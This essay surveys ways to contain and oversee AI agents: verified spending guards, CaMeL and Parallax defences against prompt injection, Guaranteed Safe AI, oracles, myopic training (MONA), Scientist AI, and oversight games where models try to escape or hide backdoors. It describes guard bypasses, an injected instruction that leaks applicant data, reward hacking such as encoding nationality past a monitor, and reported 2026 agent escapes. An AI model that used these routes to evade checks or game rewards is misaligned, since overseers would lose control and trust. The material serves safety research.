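The table shows only one sequence of requests, and a determined agent could try billions. A proof by induction covers all of them:

1. At the start of the day the total is zero, which is within the limit.
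2. Suppose the total is within the limit just before some request. If the guard refuses, the total stays the same. If the guard pays, it has just checked that the new total is no more than $100. In both cases the total is still within the limit afterwards.
3. The total therefore starts within the limit and no request can take it over, so it is within the limit after one request, two requests or a million.

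This argument holds however the agent chooses its requests. Even a superintelligence could spend no more than $100 through this guard. The guard doesn't have to recognise the agent's plan, because it only adds two numbers and compares the result with a limit.

### The general theorem

Moon and Varshney turn this kind of argument into a general method called containment verification. They start with a typed action boundary, which is a fixed list of the kinds of action the software accepts and the form each must take. In the example, the software accepts only payments, each a positive whole number of cents. They then represent the AI as a havoc oracle, an empty procedure that may return any action on the list at any time. The proof must hold for every action the oracle might return, so it needs no assumptions about the AI's training, intelligence or goals.

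A policy defines which effects the guard may allow. It can refer to the action, the resulting effect, and the guard's records before and after the action. The spending limit is one such policy.

Real guards are more complicated than the one in the example. A payment program might keep a list of every purchase, with dates and suppliers, but no running total. Moon and Varshney therefore prove the policy for a simple model of the guard, then use a refinement proof to connect the model to the real guard. In the laboratory example, they would need to show that the model's total always equals the sum of the real program's list, and that whenever the real program pays or refuses, the model could do the same. Their soundness theorem states that if the model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, and every step of the real guard matches a step of the model in a way that preserves the policy,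 then the real guard also obeys the policy for every sequence. Turing's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the proof concerns one program that people wrote with a proof in mind.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The policy allowed an agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. AI models wrote the formal descriptions and the proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, accepted them. Checking each part took less than three seconds. In a test on a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, the finished program let through only the permitted ones.

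As far as they know, nobody had proved such a result about an agent framework before. But PocketFlow's boundary had only four kinds of action, and they acknowledge that the real engineering test will be frameworks with dozens.

### Gaps around the proof

Dafny rejects incorrect proofs, so the remaining dangers are actions that bypass the guard and policies that don't match what people wanted.

Suppose the laboratory's agent also has a web browser and finds the laboratory's credit card number in an old email. It can spend thousands of dollars on a supplier's website without sending the guard a request. The guard's total stays at zero, and the theorem remains true. The missing condition is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the guard, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. They rely on sandboxes to close other routes, but they point out that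 one flaw in the Linux kernel, Copy Fail, went undiscovered for almost ten years.

Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of the AI's capability. This is true of the theorem but less true of a working system. The theorem assumes that the kernel, the hardware and the code that passes requests to the guard have no flaws that matter, and a more capable agent is better at finding such flaws. The proof still helps a great deal, because it removes one large target for attack and leaves defenders with fewer places to watch.

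Some boundaries are also too wide for a proof to guarantee much. If the permitted actions include running any command on the computer, the agent can do almost anything. A developer who wants a strong guarantee has to limit the agent to a short list of specific actions, which makes it less useful for unexpected tasks.

Mistakes in a policy can be hard to notice. Suppose the laboratory's programmer forgot to require positive amounts. The agent could request a payment of minus $500, which the bank would ignore but the guard would subtract from its total. The agent could then spend $600 before the total reached the $100 limit. The induction would still be valid, but it would prove only that the recorded total stayed within the limit, not that the agent's spending did. The guard might also handle two $60 requests at the same moment and approve both before adding either to the total. Moon and Varshney's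 model does not cover simultaneous actions.

Moon and Varshney found a related problem in their own tests. An AI that could see the program's code wrote a safety rule about a record that the program never filled in. A rule about an empty record is always true, so Dafny accepted it, and it also passed three further checks they had designed to catch worthless specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found more generally that when software translates ordinary language into formal rules, the rules usually have correct grammar but often have the wrong meaning.

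Even a perfect policy on addresses would not block the slanted Friday summary. Similarly, Fokou says that Parallax does not cover cases where an agent persuades its user to do something harmful by hand.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A guard can limit the influence of hidden instructions in the material an agent reads, though it may not be able to recognise a misleading email. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for this purpose in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program that sets out every step. The quarantined model reads the outside material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against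 security policies before each action.

If the laboratory asks for a summary of this week's papers, the privileged model might write a program that downloads the papers, passes them to the quarantined model to summarise, and emails the result to the team. Hidden instructions in a paper could spoil the summary, but they couldn't add a step that emails the laboratory's files to a competitor, because the privileged model writes the program before any paper is downloaded.

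This protection makes agents less useful. Many tasks require an agent to look at something before deciding what to do next, but CaMeL has to fix its possible steps in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks for teams of agents and found that adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better planning reduces the loss.

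Other tests also found a substantial loss of performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL withstood all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version for agents that operate a computer through its screen kept at most 57% of the performance of the larger models. The three results come from different tasks and set-ups, so they can't be combined into a single estimate of the loss.

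The benefit also depends on the model. In a separate benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that without CaMeL, hidden instructions succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore made no measurable difference to GPT-5.5's security in this benchmark. A company using GPT-5.5 may still have reason to accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for CaMeL's protection, because these attacks were fixed and attackers who adapt to a particular model do better. In large-scale tests, adaptive attackers have broken through every leading model covered.

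CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend from one agent to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent looked up job applicants in a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them, all using CaMeL. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary. An entry in the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator correctly treated the entry as untrusted data, but included it in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's instructions, so it emailed the details to the outside address. A revised version that passes data separately from instructions stopped every attack in the benchmark.

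Some tasks also require the agent to take instructions from a document, and separating instructions from data cannot help when the user has asked for this. In one test in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the user told an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program to carry out whatever the file requested, and the attack succeeded with security policies off.

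### Parallax and propose–verify–act–verify

Fokou's Parallax lets the model change its plan as it works, but runs it in a process with no access to files, the network or any tool. A second process checks the model's requests, starting with fixed rules. Harder cases go to pattern-matching software and a small classifier, then to a separate language model, and finally to a person. If any check breaks down, Parallax blocks the action. It also saves a copy of a file before changing or deleting it so that people can undo a mistake, but it can't recall a sent email.

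To test the design, Fokou assumed that an attacker had taken over the model completely, and sent requests straight to the checking process. Across 280 test cases, Parallax blocked 98.9% of attacks and no legitimate requests in its normal configuration, and 100% of attacks in its strictest. These are good results from a demanding test, but they don't prove the design safe. Only the separation between the two processes is architectural. A classifier or a language model often determines whether a request is harmful, and an agent with unlimited attempts would look for attacks like the 1.1% that got through in the normal configuration.

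ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, proposes checks before and after each action, in a cycle called propose–verify–act–verify. Every operation has a written contract that states what must be true at the start and at the end. Conventional programs check structural matters, such as whether an agent is using the approved version of the contract. AI filters assess the meaning of the content, and ElBendary accepts that no structural rule can make up for a weak filter. The architecture is still a proposal, illustrated with an example about screening job applicants, and ElBendary describes its correctness arguments as "not formal proofs".

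According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, runtime monitoring, which checks actions as an agent attempts them, is the only approach in this field with demonstrated use in production. The survey also notes that in one benchmark, blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, a guard might let an agent cancel a customer's flight but block it from booking another. The customer would then have no flight, even though each of the guard's decisions could be correct.

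### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious programme tries to prove that an AI's actions will have acceptable consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

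Suppose the battery laboratory wants an AI to run a robot that mixes electrolytes. A guard like the one for payments could limit the quantity of each chemical. But the laboratory wants to avoid fires, and whether a mixture will catch fire depends on chemistry that the guard doesn't model. The specification might be that the chance of a fire on any day stays below one in a million. The world model would describe the chemicals, the room temperature and the robot's errors, and the verifier would have to show that the AI's plan keeps the chance of a fire below that limit.

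Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the related argument that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and that people should be very sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

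Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan is safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model are harmless. Still, a useful long-term guarantee requires a very small ε, and someone has to justify the value chosen.

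They also argue that an AI could only carry out a complicated and dangerous plan if it could predict the world accurately, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a verifier has to account for every route. An AI's understanding may also take a form that people can't inspect. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing those assumptions down in a model at least lets other people criticise them.

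Specifying harm may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. The researchers suggest using narrower substitutes where possible, such as a limit on the toxicity of any molecule that an AI designs.

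Human behaviour is another difficulty, because nobody can write an accurate model of a person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier could require the AI's plan to be safe for a whole range of possible human behaviour. This works well for a robot that has to avoid people wherever they walk, but it would work badly for an AI that gives advice, since the range would have to include people who misunderstand the advice or follow it recklessly, and almost no useful advice is safe for everyone.

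### Cheaper proofs and the Safeguarded AI programme

Proofs about software used to take experts so long that few organisations attempted them. AI is quickly reducing that time. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist, using consumer AI subscriptions, built and verified a complete system, from the application down to the chip design, in five weeks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that AI will make it practical for much more of the infrastructure that AI systems run on.

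Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made the largest investment in these ideas of any organisation described here, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple led it at first. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper.

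That plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised proof-writing AI, because general models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new aims in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI*, by Ammann, reports that £18 million moved from machine learning to modelling and verification tools. It also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

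This narrower goal has a good precedent. In HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, verified software, including the operating system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann expects AI to make such proofs easier to produce, and notes that trust in the software will then depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully.

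The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists cybersecurity funding as still open. The programme's current work is mostly about using AI to verify other software, which is far from proving that an AI's plans are harmless. This work could still strengthen containment, because a payment guard running on a verified kernel gives an agent far fewer flaws to exploit than the same guard running on Linux.

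## Can an AI be designed to be useful without acting on its own?

A verified guard limits what an agent can do, but not what it can plan. Some researchers would rather remove the agent's reasons to plan against people. They propose AI that only answers questions, or AI whose training never rewards it for distant results. These designs remove some of an AI's incentives to deceive people or seek power, but they also make it less useful, and the designs with the strongest guarantees are mostly theoretical.

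### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control one, including physical confinement, limits on what it knows, and attempts to shape its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

An oracle can still be dangerous because people act on its answers. If the battery laboratory always buys from the supplier its oracle recommends, the oracle is in effect choosing the supplier. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world this way. It might trick or blackmail its keepers, or give answers whose consequences eventually lead to its release.

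An oracle can also do harm just by trying to be right. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may phrase its answer as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 fictional companies, when investors read a prediction of a company's profit, the actual profit becomes 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 without a published prediction, publishing a prediction of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. Publishing a prediction of 10.5 produces a profit of exactly 10.5, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would do best by announcing 10.5.

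Their *counterfactual oracle* removes this incentive. On a few randomly chosen occasions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions the oracle gets no reward, and the system shuts it down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

R = I × S,

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a score such as minus the squared error, which is highest on average for an honest estimate. Influencing readers earns the oracle nothing, because it gets a reward only when there are no readers.

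In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones, because it kept predicting 6 for a company that then made 7.8. The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is what people want from a warning. If the battery laboratory asks how many cells will overheat next month, it wants to know how many will overheat if it does nothing, so that it can intervene.

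The design requires an automatic system that can score the answer without anyone reading it and that the oracle cannot manipulate. If the laboratory asks whether a new electrolyte will work, it has to test the electrolyte even when the answer is hidden. It also cannot ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the more basic objection that nobody knows how to train an oracle that reliably ignores all the effects of its own predictions.

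The *low-bandwidth oracle* instead chooses from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. Suppose the list contains five companies and the question is whose shares will do best this week. The oracle gets a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second, and so on down to 0 for last place. People read the answer, so it can again become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Naming a company may lead investors to buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

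This oracle can handle some questions that are hard to score. A funder could ask which of several research projects to support, fund the oracle's choice and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of the results can be entirely subjective.

However, several short answers can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. They might ask two oracles for five bits each. Unless they can score and shut down the first before starting the second, each could supply half of a harmful message. For the same reason, each oracle's reward has to end with its own question. *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, acknowledges that people can't ask these oracles whatever they like or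 have long discussions with them to clarify terms.

### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design for an AI that could have those longer discussions. Its computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Each session is called an episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

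The AI is called "myopic" because it chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward from that episode. Seizing power in the outside world would therefore bring it no additional reward, even if it knew exactly how to do so.

The argument has a gap because the AI has to learn how its rewards work and might get this wrong. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up containing. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number. Past episodes might never contradict this belief, because nobody had yet tampered with the memory.

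Cohen and colleagues respond by making the AI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more units than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight, other things being equal. A model that tracks how the outside world affects the current reward should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

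They prove that the probability that the AI will eventually settle permanently on "benign" models, in which nothing it causes outside the room can affect its reward for the current episode, approaches 1 as β approaches zero. They also prove that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it is learning.

The safety theorem depends on these assumptions:

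- The AI considers a set of possible worlds that includes the real one.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and the room lets no information out while the door is closed.

The first assumption makes the AI impossible to build as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The evidence for the second is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger simulated environments. The theorem also gives no date by which the AI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the AI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough to plan anything elaborate outside, but their argument for this is informal.

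Even a perfect version of this design would have effects outside the room, because the operator eventually leaves with the AI's answers. The AI's reward depends on convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. For example, a bad electrolyte recipe that looked good to the operator would earn the full reward, even though using it could start a fire.

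### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies short-sighted training to existing language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each step partly for what it leads to later. For example, if an agent chooses which battery measurements to record, then writes a report, and is rewarded for how good the battery looks, it may learn to record only flattering measurements because they lead to a better report.

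MONA doesn't credit a step with rewards that arrive later. An overseer judges in advance how useful each step is likely to be, and training maximises only the immediate reward plus that approval. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but training favours the plan because each step makes sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under MONA has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's approval.

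The MONA paper compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, the model's code scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones.

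In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then made a decision from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, but whether the applicant's income exceeded their spending predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor detected almost none of this, and average penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

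The third was a simple grid in which a program earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the game after the first box. The ordinary program learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, while the MONA program pushed in a single box as intended.

These results are encouraging because MONA prevented the cheating without anyone having to detect it. But the language model tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers had to tell the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user.

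The overseer must also judge a step without seeing its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals came back. An agent trained without results also has a harder time discovering good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, for example, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts first thought was a mistake and that an overseer would probably not have approved.

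Because of this loss, Farquhar and colleagues advised in January 2025 against training current systems with MONA, and recommended better monitoring instead. They considered the dangers limited at the time. The escapes of 2026 make their advice less convincing, although nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented them.

### AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI needs to be a single agent. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a limited task and then stop. To develop a new battery, one service might search the literature, another propose electrolytes, and a third estimate the fire risk, with a person choosing what to make. Each service could be far better than any human at its task. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any one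 system improving itself in pursuit of a goal.

This corrects the assumption that very capable AI must have long-term goals of its own. But the safety of the collection depends on how people connect the services. If the laboratory replaces the person with a program that orders whatever the services recommend, tests it and asks them again, the laboratory has built an agent out of services. Today's agents have a similar design, in which ordinary software runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools.

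### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads research on a more unified alternative. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that explains the world without trying to change it. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this an architectural bet, in which growing capability goes into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended action.

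*The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the central component, called the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and outputs a probability, such as 0.05. An ordinary language model estimates which words are likely to come next, not whether a statement is true.

To train the Predictor, developers first relabel the data. They record measurements, the output of computer programs and proved mathematics as facts, and everything else as claims, noting who made each claim and where. For example, if a supplier says its electrolyte can't burn, the data would record that the supplier said so, and the Predictor would have to weigh the claim against the evidence. LawZero expects this to stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and deceptions in human writing.

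The second requirement is consequence invariance, which means the training signal must never depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. Training scores the Predictor against a fixed set of data that its answers can't change, so the Predictor gets no reward for steering events. Hiding the counterfactual oracle's answers serves the same purpose.

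The Predictor could also screen answers for harm. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm and how likely the same harm is without it. If the difference is above a set limit, the software withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the software withholds the prediction.

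The same method could check an agent's proposed actions. When the laboratory's agent submits its Friday summary, the guard could estimate the chance that the summary will mislead the team into abandoning a good electrolyte, which an address list can't do. Unlike the proof about a spending limit, this estimate is only as accurate as the Predictor's model of batteries, the team and the agent.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case in July. It argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers. Training does not reward such dishonesty, and it penalises the inaccurate probabilities that would be involved. LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other.

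That conclusion applies to hidden goals in the Predictor. LawZero says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents built on the Predictor. An accurate answer about a toxin is more dangerous than an inaccurate one when the user intends harm, so the design also needs the guard.

The evidence by mid-2026 was mainly theoretical. LawZero proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind its safety case. It also lists an experimental study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, which found that they could often detect and locate artificial disturbances in their own internal processing. This finding is relevant to whether a model might recognise that it is being trained, but the study did not test Scientist AI. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate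 core components at scale.

A good predictor would also be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could list a thousand possible actions, ask the predictor which was most likely to achieve some goal, carry it out and repeat. LawZero proposes keeping any such agency in separate code that people can inspect, with the guard checking the code's outputs. This is safer than having the goals hidden inside a neural network, but it can't stop someone who obtains the Predictor from writing a different program around it.

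### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. When he wrote in March 2025, he considered this combination unique to humans. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is highly intelligent at one task but neither general nor autonomous. A chatbot is general but mostly waits for instructions. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" that does not combine all three properties, and he would make them strictly liable for harm from systems that do.

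The claim is more convincing for loss of control than for harm in general. A system trained only on protein data can't plan how to evade the people who run it, and a system that waits for instructions has fewer chances to evade them. But a narrow program that finds and exploits software flaws could do great damage without being general, and a person could use a very capable chatbot to plan an attack. Aguirre accepts that tools will be disruptive, but thinks people can govern their risks as they do those of other powerful technologies.

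LawZero makes a similar division. It describes agency as depending on the actions a system can take, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence. It aims to limit the first two while increasing the third. In both approaches, these properties are matters of degree, so someone still has to decide where to set the limits.

### Whether agents outcompete tools

The main objection to all these designs is that people will prefer agents. The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An agent is more useful because nobody has to carry out its suggestions. If a person spends a minute approving each step of a 200-step task, the approvals alone take more than three hours. Gwern also argued that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to compute, what data to look at and which experiments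 to run learns more from the same resources.

The rapid spread of agents since 2025 supports the first part of the argument. Aguirre explains that agents are commercially attractive because a business will pay much more for a system that replaces a worker than for one that makes the worker more productive. OpenAI paused some of its work after its agents escaped, but it did not go back to building only tools.

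There is also good evidence for the second part. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 showed that OpenAI's models became much more capable without getting better at predicting text. The later models gained much of their ability from training that rewarded them for good results, which the Scientist AI design excludes. This suggests that a system trained only to predict would start well behind these models in capability. It doesn't prove that a useful AI must act in the world, because people can use o3 just to answer questions.

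People still use tools where they want to make the decision themselves, or where they only need information, such as a protein's shape. Drexler's vision has been only partly fulfilled. Many companies offer AI for limited tasks, but they increasingly use general agents to do them.

Bengio and colleagues argue that choosing good experiments doesn't require an agent. If one theory predicts that a battery will keep 80% of its capacity after 100 charges and another predicts 60%, a predictor can identify that measuring the capacity at that point would be informative, and a person can run the test. This answers part of Gwern's argument about learning, although a laboratory may still work faster if an agent also runs the tests.

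Aguirre replies that competition is a reason for regulation. If unrestricted agents are more profitable, liability and limits on computation can change what companies find worth building. That could work, but it depends on governments enforcing the rules against companies and rivals with strong reasons to break them.

LawZero's most practical reply is that Scientist AI can guard agents instead of replacing them. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to existing models, and that a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude is only a possibility for later. A company could then keep its agents and still block some of their harmful actions. Scientist AI would largely avoid competing with agents, provided that the guard costs little to run and rarely blocks useful work. But the guard would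 have to predict the consequences of plans made by agents that may be more capable than it is.

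## Can overseers keep up with AI systems stronger than themselves?

A person who reads an agent's mail before releasing it faces the same difficulty as LawZero's guard. People sometimes supervise experts who know more than they do. A patient can get a second opinion, and a hospital can compare surgeons' results. But a misaligned AI might mislead its overseer, and if it is the most capable system in the world, nobody better informed can give a second opinion. Experiments suggest that weak overseers can catch somewhat stronger systems at some tasks, but succeed less often as the gap widens. Overseers also rely heavily on models' written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable.

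### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight uses AI help to let people, or weaker AI systems that people trust, check stronger ones. It works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes a while by hand, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument, because the other debater has a reason to point it out. The battery laboratory could have two systems debate whether the Friday summary is fair. If the summary left out Tuesday's good result for the new electrolyte, one debater could show the staff that result.

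Debate can still fail if the debaters cooperate to deceive the judge, or if one side is easier to argue for whether or not it is true. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) mentions both problems but has the narrower aim of measuring how an overseer's chance of success depends on how much stronger its opponent is.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard":

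- **Mafia.** Five villagers, the Guards, try to work out which sixth player is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate.** Two debaters, the Houdinis, argue opposite answers to a question for three rounds, and the Guard decides who is right.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a flaw in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code for anything suspicious.
- **Wargames.** The Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model narrates what happens over five simulated months.

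They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating G and the Houdini has rating H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one as a Guard and one as a Houdini. They then compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

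| Game | What greater general capability brought | Overseer's estimated success against a system 400 general points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, the Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters stayed about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, the Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis stayed about the same | 9.4% |

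At this gap, the overseer usually loses three of the four games. It does much better in the fourth, Debate, but barely beats the 50% success rate a judge would get by tossing a coin.

These percentages are rough. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond what Engels and colleagues tested. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they played hostile roles because they were instructed to. Results in Wargames may depend as much on the narrator's storytelling as on the players. In 12% of the transcripts, the narrator introduced the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate.

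Backdoor Code seems the most worrying game, because attackers gained more from general capability than defenders did. But stronger models were only more likely to produce working code, and were no better at hiding a backdoor once it worked. The game therefore gives little evidence that deception improves faster than detection. However, *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on detecting deception in negotiations between unequal models, cites experiments in which deception intensified as the capability gap grew.

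The capability gap between overseer and system matters more here than the absolute capability of either. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guards (the overseers) gained more than the Houdinis (the systems they oversee) from each extra point of general rating, so oversight would get easier if both sides improved equally. This only helps developers who have a trustworthy overseer that improves as quickly as the system it oversees.

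### A chain of overseers

One way to get such an overseer is to build a chain, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger system passes, it oversees the next, and so on up to the system that people want to use. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each step.

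A longer chain of overseers makes each step easier but adds steps that could fail. In the following example, the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, ratings in the game rise point for point with general ratings, and the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Links in the chain | General gap at each link | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
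|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four links works much better than a single link, and also better than a chain of eight. For some other settings, Engels and colleagues calculate that a chain would raise the overseer's chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

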